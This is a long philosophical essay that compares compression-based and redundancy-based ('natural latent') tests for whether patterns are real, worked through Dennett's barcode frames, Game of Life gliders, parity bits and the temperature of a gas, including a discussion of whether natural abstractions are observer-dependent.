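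In this example, Brown's pattern adds detail to Jones's, but Dennett also described rival patterns that conflict. Jones and Brown each predict what a woman named Ella will do by attributing beliefs and desires to her. They agree about most of her choices, but one might expect her to order the steak and the other the lobster. Each treats his own wrong predictions as noise. If neither can find any pattern in the cases where only the other is right, both men may keep predicting well indefinitely. Dennett held that no deeper fact would then settle which beliefs Ella really has.

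The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared rival interpretations of a person to Fahrenheit and Celsius, two scales for the same temperatures. Dennett thought the analogy was flawed because temperatures can be converted between the scales, while Jones and Brown would sometimes bet against each other.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if a cleaner version of the pattern in people's behaviour exists in their brains, as clean bar code exists in the program that produced the first frames. Dennett answered with a second set of frames, which he made in roughly the reverse order. He scattered black dots around five centres, which gave dark bands without edges. A program then repeatedly picked three dots in a vertical line and gave all three the colour of the majority. This produced fairly sharp bars, although no clean bars had existed at any stage. Brons argues that Dennett's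 case depends on this second understanding of noise, in which the noisy dots come first and bar code is an idealization of them.

### Any pattern plus some noise

If Jones and Brown can both be right, perhaps every pattern in data is real. McAllister (2026) argues for this view in *Is any pattern nonreal?*, as he did in earlier papers. One can write any data set as the sum of any pattern of the same length and a remainder, which counts as noise. Scientists often split the same data in several ways. In measurements of sea level, for example, oceanographers find both an ellipsoid caused by the earth's rotation and broad hills and valleys caused by uneven gravity, which put the sea around Iceland some 150 metres higher than the sea around Sri Lanka. Each pattern is part of the noise for someone studying the other. McAllister concludes that since the world causes all of the data, it must also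 cause every component we could pick out.

Most of these splits save no bits. For the dot frames, a split consists of a pattern and a list of dots to flip. Horizontal stripes one dot high are about as simple as bar code, but they differ from it on exactly half of the 900 dots, so they also differ from a noisy frame on half the dots on average. Describing frame B as stripes plus corrections therefore takes about 935 bits, compared with 458 for bar code. More than 99.9% of the 2⁹⁰⁰ possible patterns differ from any given frame on between 400 and 500 dots. Stating how many dots differ and which ones then takes at least 896 bits, so such a pattern saves bits only if it can be described in 3 bits or fewer.

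*Is any pattern nonreal?* counts all of these splits as patterns, whereas *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* uses a narrower sense, in which data have a pattern if and only if they are compressible. According to the Santa Fe Institute, Tyler Millhouse, who wrote the second paper, doesn't consider compressibility sufficient on its own. He has also proposed looking at the interpretation that connects a pattern to the data. If the data fit the pattern well, a short program should be able to compute that interpretation.

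McAllister argues against using compression at all. Suppose one pattern in some data has a cause and another has none. He says that by changing the other causes at work, we could produce new data that the uncaused pattern compresses better. He is partly right, because enough noise can hide a pattern that has a cause. But random flips would almost never make stripes compress a frame well. Someone would have to choose flips that favoured stripes, and the stripes would then have a cause too.

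Frame F also counts against the claim that every pattern is evidence of some structure in the world. Evidence for a structure should be more likely if the structure exists than if it doesn't. The dots in F would have been just as likely if the program had started from stripes or a blank sheet, so they aren't evidence of bar code.

Andersen (2024), in *Pattern Ontologies At Work*, responds differently to invented patterns that technically meet the definition. She argues that critics who rely on them misunderstand the definition's purpose, which was never to decide which particular patterns to accept. This defends the definition, but we still need another way to choose between patterns.

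### Printing the bars twice

The redundancy test requires at least two observables, so suppose the program prints each pattern twice. Nine coin flips decide the colours of the nine bars. In each print, the program then flips each dot with probability 0.25, as in frames A and C, independently of the other print.

We can guess a bar's colour from one print by taking the majority colour of its 100 dots, and the guess will be wrong for about one bar in 23 million. A single print therefore leaves less than two millionths of a bit of uncertainty about all nine colours, so redundancy very nearly holds. Mediation holds exactly, because someone who knows the colours learns nothing about one print from seeing the other.

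The table compares these nine colours with coarser and finer patterns. The code lengths treat whatever the pattern doesn't cover as noise and exclude the bits for stating the bars' positions.

| Candidate latent | Bits it carries | Code length of the first print | Bits of the latent that the second print leaves unknown | Bits the prints still share, given the latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0 | 900 | 0 | 9 |
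| Colours of the first five bars | 5 | 811 | 0 | 4 |
| Colours of all nine bars | 9 | 739 | 0 | 0 |
| All nine colours, and the first flipped dot in each bar of the first print | 38 | 739 | 29 | 0 |
| Every dot in the first print | 739 | 739 | 730 | 0 |

Every candidate except the constant has a shorter code than the plain listing, so each of these counts as a real pattern. The last three have the same code length, because adding the first flipped dots to the pattern takes 29 bits but shortens the list of corrections by the same amount. The total length therefore doesn't show where the pattern ends and the noise begins. Choosing the simplest pattern with the shortest total would break the tie, again in favour of the nine colours, but Dennett's test has no such rule.

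The redundancy test rules out the finer patterns because the second print has different flipped dots. It rules out the coarser ones because the prints still share the colours that those patterns omit. Only the nine colours meet both conditions. Because natural latents are unique up to relabelling, any other natural latent would relate to the nine colours as Fahrenheit relates to Celsius. In this respect natural latents fit Davidson's analogy better than Dennett's. But the result doesn't settle the dispute about Ella, because it applies only to observers who make the same predictions.

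The test can also favour Brown over Jones. Suppose most of the noise comes from a printer fault that flips 31% of the dots in one of 16 equally likely regular arrangements, and the arrangement is the same in both prints. Each dot also has an independent 5% chance of being flipped. Jones, who knows only the bars, mispredicts 33% of the dots, while Brown, who has worked out the fault, mispredicts 5%. The prints now share 13 bits, 9 for the colours and 4 for the fault. Jones's pattern omits the 4 bits for the fault, so Brown's is the natural latent. Brown would have no advantage on the second print if he had only memorised the flips in the first.

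McAllister considers a similar comparison, in which one might call a pattern projectable if it fits a second data set with no more noise than the first. He objects that this makes reality depend on an arbitrary level of noise, and that the order in which scientists collect data can't affect what exists. Neither objection works well against the redundancy test, which treats the two prints alike whichever came first and doesn't require a low level of noise. At frame E's 33% noise rate, a single print still gives all nine colours correctly 99.8% of the time. The tolerance ε is still a choice, but any value from 0.00001 bits to just under 4 bits would select the same candidate from the table.

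One of McAllister's own examples fits the redundancy test. Astrophysicists studying the spectra of stars used to disregard the dark lines that ozone in the earth's atmosphere adds. In 2005, Elizabeth Griffin used those lines to study how ozone levels had changed during the twentieth century. McAllister says the lines were noise for one purpose and evidence for another. But light from different stars passes through the same atmosphere, so spectra taken on the same night should contain much the same information about ozone. Most patterns one could pick out of a single spectrum would not reappear in the next.

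Two prints from one machine would not meet Ladyman's stricter test. One of his examples is the acceptance of atoms in the early twentieth century. The mathematician Henri Poincaré was convinced when Jean Perrin obtained matching figures for the number of atoms by completely different methods. Such agreement is harder to explain by a fault in one instrument, whereas two prints from a faulty printer would both show the fault.

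### Whose probabilities the test uses

The calculation for the two prints assumed that coin flips chose the colours of the bars, but Dennett's program always started from the same bars. Someone who knows this learns nothing about frame C from frame A, so the only natural latent is a constant. For someone who knows that the bars alternate, but not whether the first one is black, the natural latent has 1 bit. For someone who thinks coin flips chose the colours, it has 9 bits.

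A fourth observer could look at the same two sheets of paper as the other three and consider all 2⁹⁰⁰ patterns equally likely. With 25% noise, this observer expects the two prints to agree on 62.5% of their dots and so share about 41 bits. A constant leaves all 41 bits unexplained. The original colours of the 900 dots would explain them, but those colours contain 900 bits, and 730 of these remain unknown after seeing a single print.

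A natural latent is therefore relative to a probability distribution, which the theorems assume the agents share. If a machine chooses the colours by tossing coins, the distribution describes how the machine behaves, and people who study enough of its prints can come to agree on it. It is much less clear what would make one distribution correct for a pattern that occurs only once.

Compression involves a similar choice. A code that uses L bits for a frame is the best code for someone who gives that frame a probability of 2⁻ᴸ, so choosing a language is much like choosing a probability distribution. But the invariance theorem limits how much the length of a frame's shortest description can differ between two general-purpose languages, while no theorem sets such a limit on the difference between two observers' probabilities.

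The two tests also differ in what they describe, since compression applies to a particular frame and redundancy to the process that produces frames. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a review of a collection of Dennett's essays, points out that the process can be easier to describe than the frame. Frame F almost certainly has no description much shorter than a full listing, but a very short program can produce frames like it by tossing a coin for each dot.

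### Cutting up a single print

Compression needs only one string, and Petersen (2018) takes advantage of this in *Composition as pattern* when he asks which collections of things make up a single object. He proposes, roughly, that things make up an object when they form a real pattern together, so a table is an object but a table and a person named Robin don't combine into another one. He limits the proposal to arrangements at a single moment, where there is no second sample to compare. To exclude contrived languages, he suggests using a very small computer as the standard. Failing that, he would treat complexity as relative, like velocity.

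Petersen later gave a related talk, "Abstraction by patterns", at the 2024 ILIAD conference on AI alignment theory. His chapter "Abstractions by patterns" appears in the 2026 MIT Press book on Dennett's real patterns that he co-edited. McAllister's chapter in the same book compares two data sets by their levels of noise, but doesn't measure the information they share.

To apply the redundancy test to a single print, we have to cut it into parts, and the result depends on the cut. If we separate the top five rows from the bottom five, each half contains 50 dots from every bar and leaves only about 0.003 bits of uncertainty about the nine colours, so the colours are still an excellent natural latent. If we cut the print down the middle instead, each half contains four whole bars and half of the fifth. The halves share only the colour of the fifth bar, so the natural latent has 1 bit. The other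 eight colours are just as visible as before, but each appears in only one half.

If we treat each of the 900 dots as a separate observable, strong redundancy fails, because a single dot has the wrong colour a quarter of the time. Weak redundancy works much better, because we can leave out any one dot and still recover all nine colours from the others, so we don't need to choose between a horizontal and a vertical cut. Small changes to how we divide the frame into parts don't matter much either. Dennett noted that if we rewrite frame B as hexadecimal digits, each standing for four dots in a row, the bars become almost impossible to see. But we can still recover all nine colours from any 224 of the 225 digits.

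## A glider in the Game of Life

Dennett's bars appear in the same dots every time the program prints them, but a glider in the Game of Life keeps moving to new cells, so no fixed set of cells is the glider. The mathematician John Horton Conway invented the game, and Gardner (1970) explained it to a wide audience in *The Game of Life, Part I*.

Life runs on a grid of square cells, each either live or empty. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones, and all cells update at the same time at each tick. A live cell stays live if it has two or three live neighbours and otherwise dies. An empty cell becomes live if exactly three of its neighbours are live.

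A glider has five live cells. In one of its forms, three are in a row, the fourth is above the right-hand end of the row, and the fifth is diagonally up and to the left of the fourth. After two ticks the glider is a mirror image of its original form, slightly shifted. After four it returns to that form, one cell further down and to the right. Nothing in Life can travel faster than one cell per tick, which Conway called the speed of light, so a glider moves at a quarter of that speed.

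### What the glider saves

On a grid of 100 by 100 cells where anything that leaves on one side comes back on the other, listing a frame cell by cell takes 10,000 bits. If the grid contains only one glider, the glider has 10,000 possible positions, four directions and four phases. That makes 160,000 possible frames, and identifying one takes 17.3 bits. Later frames take no further bits, because the rules produce them from the first.

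Most of this saving comes from the empty cells. Without the concept of a glider, specifying the five live cells takes 59.5 bits. The concept saves another 42 bits, minus about 9 to describe the glider's shape as a 3-by-3 square. An awkward coding language could cancel this small margin, but the margin grows with the number of gliders. For ten gliders, a list of live cells takes 450 bits and a list of gliders takes 151.

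Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, summarises Dennett's claim that tracking high-level objects in Life lets us describe and predict the grid in fewer bits than encoding every cell at every step. Some of this saving comes from the rules rather than the glider. Listing 100 frames of a 10,000-cell grid takes a million bits, but anyone who knows the rules can work out every later frame from the first, whatever it contains.

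Recognizing the glider greatly reduces the computation needed to predict later frames. Using the rules to find the frame 400 ticks later means updating 10,000 cells 400 times, or 4 million updates. Someone who knows about gliders can divide 400 by 4 and conclude that this one has moved 100 cells diagonally, back to where it began. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't reflect this difference because it measures a program's length, not its running time. According to Gładziejewski, the observer enters Dennett's account here, by deciding how to trade off detail, accuracy and computing effort.

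Kolmogorov complexity also cannot be computed in general, so Gładziejewski replaces it with the total description length under a given model. This measure can rank only models that someone has proposed. He compares three models of the string 0110111001101110 and prefers one with a total of 10 bits. But the string is 01101110 written twice, which takes 8 bits by his method of counting.

### Cells, frames and windows

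For the redundancy test, suppose that all 160,000 frames are equally likely and that each cell is a separate observable. Each cell is live in only one frame out of 2,000, so looking at it removes, on average, about 0.006 of the 17.3 bits of uncertainty about the glider. Redundancy therefore fails badly.

No other latent does better. Suppose two distant cells, A and B, each determine the value of some latent on their own. Both cells can be empty, so an empty A and an empty B must imply the same value. When A is live, B is always empty, so a live A must imply that value too. The latent is therefore constant, and a constant doesn't mediate between the cells, because we can still infer from a live A that B is empty. So the single cells have no exact natural latent, although the frame is highly compressible. Even the best separate codes for the cells take 62 bits in total, 45 more than the code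 for the glider.

Now let the observables be two complete frames, one later than the other. The later frame is a function of the earlier one, so it can be computed from either frame. Once we know the later frame, the two frames share no further information. The later frame is therefore an exact natural latent, and since natural latents are unique up to relabelling, it is the only one. If the grid contains only a glider, this latent is the glider's position, direction and phase.

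This success is trivial because the argument didn't mention gliders and applies to any two complete states of any deterministic world. The latent contains everything in the first frame that affects the second. Gardner notes that a live cell on its own vanishes at the first tick, so the latent leaves it out. If the grid had a hundred other lasting patterns, the latent would include them all.

The test also wouldn't show how many patterns there were. Gardner describes a shape of five live cells called the R pentomino, which takes 1,103 ticks to settle. By then it has produced six gliders and left behind stationary and blinking shapes. Suppose an R pentomino starts at one of 10,000 positions on a much larger empty grid. The natural latent between the first frame and the frame 1,103 ticks later has 13.3 bits. We can read it as the position of the original shape or as the position of any of the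 six gliders. The test finds the information that the two frames share, but doesn't divide it into objects.

Smaller parts can separate a glider from its surroundings. Suppose we know that a glider near the top left corner is heading down and to the right. It could have started in any of eight neighbouring positions and any of four phases, which gives 5 bits of uncertainty. Three square windows, each 20 cells wide, lie along its path, each 40 cells below and 40 cells to the right of the last. The glider takes 160 ticks to travel from one window to the next. Each window also contains a block, a 2-by-2 square of live cells that never changes, in any of 16 positions well away from the glider's path. All the possibilities are equally likely, and the glider and the three blocks are independent of one another.

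| Observables | Natural latent | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Every single cell at tick 0 | None | – |
| The complete frames at ticks 0 and 160 | The glider and all three blocks | 17 |
| The first window at tick 0, the second at tick 160 and the third at tick 320 | The glider | 5 |
| All three windows at tick 0 | A constant | 0 |
| The first window at ticks 0, 160 and 320 | The first window's block | 4 |

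Windows that follow the glider pick it out because each one shows its position and phase, while the blocks differ from window to window. Describing these three windows together takes 2 × 5 = 10 fewer bits than describing them separately, by the formula from the coin example. Windows that stay in one place pick out a block instead.

If the glider's surroundings can interfere with it, the result is only approximate. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* divides possible disturbances to a glider into those that destroy it and those that don't. If there is a 10% chance that something destroys the glider between the second and third windows, the third window leaves an average of 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the glider.

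### Two random bits and their parity

All the cells together reveal the glider, but no single cell does. Synergy is information that a group of observables carries jointly but none of them carries alone. In the simplest example, two fair coin tosses give the bits A and B, and a third bit, C, is their parity, which is 0 if A and B are equal and 1 if they differ. The four possible triples, 000, 011, 101 and 110, are equally likely.

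A plain listing takes 3 bits per triple, but any two of the bits determine the third, so 2 bits are enough. In a long list, the bits needed to state the rule are negligible, and compression saves a third of the total. The parity rule is therefore a real pattern by Dennett's test.

Yet there is no natural latent over A, B and C. Suppose each bit alone determines Λ. A and B are independent, and all four combinations of their values occur. In each combination, the value of A and the value of B must imply the same Λ, so Λ is the same for all four. Any redundant latent is therefore constant, and a constant leaves the three bits dependent on one another.

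Mediation fails at the opposite extreme, because a mediator has to specify the whole triple. Suppose two triples, such as 000 and 011, are still possible once we know Λ. If B and C were independent given Λ, 001 would also be possible, but it breaks the parity rule. The same happens with any other two allowed triples, because they always differ in exactly two places.

Allowing small errors doesn't help. A and B have no information in common, so if each leaves at most ε bits of Λ unknown, Λ has at most 2ε bits in total. Knowing Λ therefore leaves at least 1 − 2ε bits of uncertainty about C, all of which A and B would remove. With ε = 0.1, the mediation error is at least 0.8 bits, almost as large as with no latent.

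Weak redundancy gives the opposite result. Any two bits determine the whole triple, and once we know the triple, the bits share no further information. The whole triple therefore qualifies as a natural latent, but it's a poor summary of the data because it leaves nothing out. The same happens with the lone glider. If we ignore any one cell, the other 9,999 still show at least four of the five live cells, so we can reconstruct the frame.

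The result also depends on how we group the bits. If A and B together form one observable and C the other, C is an exact natural latent, because A and B together determine it. If we pair A with C instead, the natural latent is B, and if we pair B with C, it is A. The three groupings are equally simple and nothing about the bits favours one over the others, yet the three latents are pairwise independent.

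### Parity over time

Parity can also be a natural latent between complete states at different times. A commenter under *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?* described a long row of coins that flip at random, but always an even number at a time, so the parity of the row never changes. Another commenter replied that parity therefore seems to play the same role as the energy of a gas, but the first maintained that it fails both mediation and redundancy.

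The two were dividing the system differently. Parity is very nearly an exact natural latent between complete rows many ticks apart, because each row reveals it and almost nothing else about the first row survives. Wentworth and Lorell describe the general case: if one part of a system's state almost certainly survives a given number of random steps, and the rest no longer depends on how it started, the surviving part is an approximate natural latent between the first and last states. But parity is useless as a latent between the individual coins in one row. If we know all the coins but one, parity is still completely uncertain, and if we also know parity, we can work out the remaining coin.

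Gardner describes another grid world, discovered by Edward Fredkin, in which information moves between synergy and redundancy. Each cell has four neighbours and is live at the next tick if an odd number of them are live now. Any pattern eventually turns into four copies of itself, placed above, below, left and right of where it started. If we start with an 8 by 8 square of random cells, the copies appear after eight ticks. The original 64 bits are then an exact natural latent over four separate patches, since each patch contains all of them. One tick earlier, a cell near the centre holds the parity of 32 of the original cells, so knowing 31 of them gives no information about whether it is live.

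The random square also shows that a natural latent needn't be a pattern in Dennett's sense. The square can't be compressed on its own, although the set of four copies can be.

### A dog and its atoms

Many everyday concepts seem to depend on synergy. The state of a single atom in a dog is also consistent with the animal being a cat or an elephant. An atom near the edge of a fixed volume may give a little information about the animal's size, but no atom comes close to showing that the animal is a dog. A precisely built nanomachine can be a harder case, because one arm might take the same position while the machine gathers material and while it travels. Only the positions of several arms together would then show what the machine is doing. If most mechanisms are like this, the redundancy test misses many of the concepts we use to understand the world.

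One reply is to use larger chunks. A piece of tissue with a few intact cells contains DNA, from which we can identify the species. We can also recognise a dog from its face, fur or bark. Larger chunks work well for dogs because animals have so many identifying features. They don't help with the nanomachine unless its larger parts also show what the whole machine is doing.

Another reply is to compare many similar individuals. Suppose we divide 2,000 dogs at random into two groups of 1,000. Either group gives good estimates of general facts about dogs, such as their size and number of legs, and the groups are roughly independent once we know these facts. A single dog would not be enough, because it might have three legs. If 1% of all dogs have three legs, then typically between 0.7% and 1.3% of the dogs in a group of 1,000 will. But these latents describe what dogs are like in general, while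 the objection was about how we know that this particular animal is a dog.

Comparing dogs also seems circular, because someone has to decide which animals are dogs before collecting 2,000 of them. Clustering algorithms deal with the same problem by starting from a rough guess. They assign each animal to the group it most resembles, recalculate what each group is like, and repeat until the groups stop changing. This may have several stable results, but usually far fewer than there are ways to sort the animals. Someone still has to supply the list of features to compare. The reply is that dogs differ from other animals in so many ways that most varied lists produce much the same group.

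Another reply is to observe the same thing over time, but this alone doesn't separate the concept of a dog from the rest of the scene. A dog is still a dog a minute later, and a nanomachine may keep travelling for thousands of steps, so each frame of a film could reveal the concept in full. But complete frames also share the dog's scars, its collar and the furniture. As in Life, the natural latent over complete frames includes everything that lasts. To isolate the concept, we also need to compare this dog with others or look at smaller parts of the scene.

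Weak redundancy is too weak a condition to settle the matter, since we can recognise a dog with far more than one atom missing. A better condition might be that most small random samples of the atoms, say 2% of them, are enough to reveal the dog. But in some artificial systems, any 2% of the parts reveal a fact and any smaller sample reveals nothing about it. One might hope to exclude these systems by limiting how much information each part can hold, assuming they need parts that hold an enormous amount.

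Secret-sharing codes from cryptography show that they don't. One such code hides a number s among a million parts by choosing a random number a and storing in part i the remainder when s + a × i is divided by a prime slightly above a million. One part reveals nothing about s, but any two reveal it, and each part holds only about 20 bits. Replacing the straight line s + a × i with a random curve of higher degree raises the number of parts needed from two to 20,000, or 2% of the total, without making the parts larger. Only a very strict limit on the size of the parts would exclude such codes.

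*Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?* gives a better argument for caring less about synergy. It considers a random function that turns a million input bits into one output bit. Someone who knows the function and all but 50 of the inputs has, on average, less than 10⁻¹⁵ bits of information about the output. Almost all functions are like this, so an observer with even small gaps in its data can use only the rare functions that are insensitive to most of their inputs. This is a good reason to expect any mind to ignore most synergistic facts about a dog's 10²⁷ or so atoms, but the argument is weak for the nanomachine, because an observer might see all of its few arms at once. I think the objection stands for such mechanisms, and compression is the better test.

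### Who chooses the parts?

All the replies about the dog involve changing the parts until a concept passes the test, so the result seems to depend on the observer's choice of parts. In the parity example it does, because A, B and C are each the natural latent under a different grouping, and there is no reason to prefer any of the groupings.

Life is different because its rules supply a geometry. A cell's next state depends only on its own current state and those of its eight neighbours. If someone shuffled the cells' labels, we could work out which cells were neighbours by watching how they affected one another. This supports Wentworth's view that the local structure of the world favours some divisions over others. But locality still leaves many windows to choose from. A window 20 cells wide, placed at random, has only about a 3% chance of containing the whole glider, and the chance that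 three such windows all contain it is about one in 30,000.

An observer could find the windows along the path by search, comparing the first window at tick 0 with every window of the same size at tick 160. More than 200 of the 10,000 candidates share the full 5 bits about the glider, all clustered around the place the glider has reached. Other windows, near the original position, share the 4 bits about the block. The search requires the probabilities of the different frames but not the concept of a glider or a block, and two observers who ran it would find the same latents. In this example, any window width from 10 to 20 cells gives the same 5-bit latent along the path.

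Other approaches try to draw the glider's boundary without comparing windows. One, which the research site LocalCharts calls the naive solution, splits Life into two interacting systems, one of which is the glider. The split has to move with the glider, which leaves its starting 3-by-3 square within 12 ticks. Steinhart's *Ontology in the Game of Life* constructs the glider out of sets to make precise the claim that it exists on a higher level than the cells. But as with Dennett's lost sock center, defining the glider precisely doesn't show that it is worth singling out.

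In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul use a glider's own organisation to derive the conditions under which it survives. Most earlier work on living things had defined such conditions from outside. Their derivation gives a reason to group the glider's cells together that doesn't depend on where anyone places a window. The approach suits things that maintain themselves, but it would be harder to apply to rain or the bias of a coin.

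The observer still has to choose a scale for the windows and an interval between them. Windows smaller than the glider can't show all of it, and windows at the same tick don't share it. For each choice, the rules and the probabilities fix which latents exist, if any. The case for calling the glider objective is stronger than the case for the parity bits, because many similar choices of local window lead to the glider. It also has an advantage under the compression test, because its 17.3-bit description is the same however we divide the grid.

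## The temperature of a gas

An observer looking for a glider has to place the windows along its path, but in a gas at equilibrium, which no longer changes on a large scale, almost any windows will do. In *The Plan* (2025), a yearly account of his research, Wentworth calls the gas a canonical example of natural abstraction. Its temperature matters for reasons that mostly concern molecules and have little to do with minds.

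Temperature measures the average kinetic energy of the molecules. A cubic millimetre of air at 300 kelvins, or 27 °C, contains about 2.4 × 10¹⁶ of them. Someone who could measure all their speeds could calculate the temperature to within about two millionths of a degree. Measuring any other cubic millimetre in the box would give the same temperature with the same precision. If we know in advance only that the temperature lies within a certain 20-degree range, two of these volumes share about 21 bits of information about it. As with the bias of a coin, we have to round the temperature to make it a good natural latent. The best rounding leaves a total error of a little over 1 bit, or about 6% of the information the two volumes share.

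The chunks must also be small compared with the box. A sealed box has a fixed total energy, so if one chunk has slightly more energy than average, the rest of the gas must have slightly less. For someone who knows the exact total, two separate cubic millimetres in a one-litre box still share about a trillionth of a bit of information. Two halves of the box share far more, because subtracting the energy of one half from the total gives the energy of the other. The exact proportion of heads in all 2,000 coin flips failed as a latent for the same reason.

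Temperature passes the compression test easily. The best code for the molecules' velocities depends on how common each velocity is, and therefore on the temperature. A code designed for air at 290 kelvins would use about 30 trillion more bits than necessary to describe the velocities in a cubic millimetre of air at 300 kelvins. Stating the temperature precisely enough to avoid this takes fewer than 30 bits.

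### Information passed along a chain

These calculations assume equilibrium, so they don't explain why the chunks come to share a temperature and very little else. Wentworth's explanation uses a result he published in 2021, *The Telephone Theorem*, named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. The original message is M0, the later ones are M1, M2 and so on, and each message depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it.

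Each step can lose information about M0 but can't add any, so I(M0; Mn) never increases as n grows. It also can't fall below zero, so it must approach a limit. Far enough down the line, each step therefore loses almost no information, either because nearly all of what remains is passed on or because none remains. For example, if each player has a 1% chance of reversing a one-bit message, 0.92 bits of information remain after one step, 0.56 after ten and 0.013 after a hundred.

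Perfect transmission requires a quantity that we can calculate from either of two successive messages, always with the same result. If Mn and Mn+1 contain the same information about M0, the probabilities of the possible values of M0 are such a quantity, because they are the same given either message. In the game, the length of a word might survive in this way even if the word itself doesn't. Exact redundancy requires the same kind of agreement between observables.

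For a gas, the messages are snapshots of all the molecules at successive times. Collisions magnify any uncertainty about the molecules' motion. In air, a molecule travels roughly 200 times its own width between collisions, so a small error in its direction grows about 200-fold at each one. An error of one part in 10³⁰ would make the direction unpredictable after about 13 collisions, or two billionths of a second. The total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box do not change. According to *The Plan*, these quantities soon contain everything that a human, an alien or a superintelligence could use to predict the gas. They are equivalent to temperature, density and pressure, and if physicists discovered another conserved quantity, it would be added to them.

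This application depends on some imprecision in the snapshots. If molecules obeyed classical mechanics exactly and we knew their exact positions and velocities, any snapshot would determine all the others, and the natural latent would be the entire state, as it was for complete frames in Life. In practice, observers have limited precision and small disturbances enter the box from outside.

A quantity can also survive without exact agreement between one step and the next. Suppose we cut two strings to match the length of an original, throw the original away, cut two more to match each of those, and so on, with an independent error of about 1 mm in every cut. After 20 rounds, we have about a million strings, each typically 4.5 mm too long or too short. But their average length is typically only 1 mm off, because the errors in later rounds largely cancel. The averages of successive rounds agree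 more and more closely, so some information about the original length survives indefinitely. Wentworth suspected that whenever agreement becomes exact only in the limit, the conserved quantity is an average of this kind.

A comment under the post called the mathematics almost tautological. On this reading, the theorem implies only that we should keep the probabilities the latest message gives for the first message, and that these probabilities eventually settle down. It gives no method for finding a quantity like energy among the functions of the molecules' positions and velocities. Lawrence Chan wrote a formal proof for *Natural Abstractions*, his 2023 review with Jenner and Lang, but *A rough and incomplete review* objects that the theorem applies only to infinite chains and isn't the limit of any sensible result about finite ones. The later theorems about natural latents don't need an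 infinite chain.

The choice of chain can also matter, although in a gas at equilibrium chains in every direction give the same temperature. In the interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Filan asked about a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of the people inside. Wentworth agreed that chains leading away from the house in different directions could give different abstractions. He said later versions of the theory instead look for whole regions that share information, such as the cone of air that contains the television signal.

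### An observer who cares about one molecule

*Natural abstractions are observer-dependent* (Soto, 2024) is a conversation between Martín Soto and Wentworth about whether the gas example shows that abstractions are objective. Soto suggested that pressure is a useful abstraction only because we care about large-scale patterns. Someone who cared about the exact position of one molecule would have no use for it.

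Wentworth answered that pressure would still be natural for that person. Pressure, temperature and volume summarise nearly all the information that an earlier state of the gas contains about a later one, and the molecule's position is part of that later state.

Soto replied that we can sort the possible arrangements of the molecules by pressure or by the position of the chosen molecule, and that the two sortings are independent. Learning the pressure therefore gives no information about where the molecule is. Pressure may be a good summary for predicting some large-scale quantities, but this observer wants to predict the molecule's position.

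Wentworth said that observers can't choose which sorting to track. Their observations determine which states they can tell apart, and they can then only discard information. Because they never observe the molecules with perfect precision, chaos soon leaves them with nothing useful for prediction beyond pressure, temperature and volume. Even someone who cares about one molecule can't predict its later position any better by using a different summary.

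These two claims are compatible. A summary can contain everything that would help predict the molecule's later position and still be of little help, because almost nothing about that position is predictable.

Soto then inferred from Wentworth's answer that if observations determine the summary, an observer with different sensors might have a different one. The summary might also depend on the observer's goals, if we define a natural abstraction as a summary for predicting one chosen quantity instead of everything the sensors can detect. Wentworth agreed with both points.

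Suppose a sensor can follow one tagged molecule through still air. The molecule's direction becomes unpredictable within nanoseconds, but it drifts only about a centimetre in the first second. In a box 10 cm wide, its starting position helps predict its current position for a few minutes. Its rough position is therefore an additional latent between states a few seconds apart, but only for an observer with this sensor. Pressure also helps that observer predict how far the molecule will drift. At half the pressure and the same temperature, it typically drifts about 40% further in the same time.

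### Better instruments and different goals

Soto asked why this dependence didn't worry Wentworth, who hopes to find an AI system's goals by recognising its internal concepts. The system might develop a goal about tiny arrangements of molecules, along with concepts that humans don't understand.

Wentworth compared some environments to a game in which players learn the winning conditions only near the end. Until then, it makes sense to gather resources and information and to build tools that would help with almost any goal. He argued that such environments favour agents that learn many natural abstractions and can pick up new ones as needed. Humans ignore most of the natural abstractions around them, but he thought they could learn basically any of them by paying attention. He expects the same of any AI system capable enough to be dangerous.

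Soto restated the argument in terms of sensors. Human eyes can't detect infrared light, but people can build thermal cameras. Other creatures would start with different senses and also extend them with instruments, until they and humans could distinguish mostly the same states. Wentworth accepted this version. Soto found it reasonable but wanted a quantitative argument, which neither of them had.

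Soto also proposed removing the observer by averaging. A property would count as a natural abstraction if it were a good summary for most observers and most goals. But this would require deciding how much weight to give each kind of observer, which he acknowledged would be difficult. If observers differed greatly, an average would also describe any one of them poorly. He concluded that what matters is how much observers' abstractions converge in practice.

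One commenter objected that an agent able to learn a concept may not learn it. Understanding a new concept may require many simpler ones, and an agent with limited time will learn only those that serve its goals. The gas example doesn't show this problem because a gas has a single set of large-scale variables, with no intermediate levels to learn first. In a more varied environment, two agents could be able to learn every natural abstraction and still learn different subsets.

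This is a good objection to the claim that all intelligent agents will have the same concepts, but a weaker objection to the claim that those concepts are objective. Someone who has never studied gases lacks the concept of temperature but needn't have a concept that conflicts with it.

Another commenter suggested that the best abstractions pick out the parts of the world with the most far-reaching effects. Soto thought this was circular, because we would first have to decide which effects to count. He argued that if we count every conceivable quantity, we can construct as many that depend on one feature of the world as on another. That is true, but most of those quantities would be as contrived as McAllister's patterns. The telephone theorem avoids this counting because it concerns how much information about a source survives at a distance, regardless of what anyone wants to do with that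 information.

### Two experimenters and a box of argon

The physicist Edwin Jaynes analysed a case, drawn from a puzzle called the Gibbs paradox, in which two observers with different instruments disagree about the thermodynamic entropy of a gas. Entropy is a measurable property that limits how much work we can get from a system. It is proportional to the number of bits needed to specify the exact state of the molecules once we know the large-scale variables.

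Suppose a partition divides a box into equal halves, each containing one mole of gas, or 6 × 10²³ atoms, at 300 kelvins. If the halves contain different gases and we remove the partition, both gases spread through the whole box. Each atom could now be in either half, which adds 1 bit of entropy per atom. The total increase is 1.2 × 10²⁴ bits, or 11.5 joules per kelvin in the units physicists use. If both halves contain the same gas, removing the partition changes nothing on a large scale, and the entropy doesn't increase. The puzzle is that the increase is the same for any two different gases, however similar, but vanishes if they are identical.

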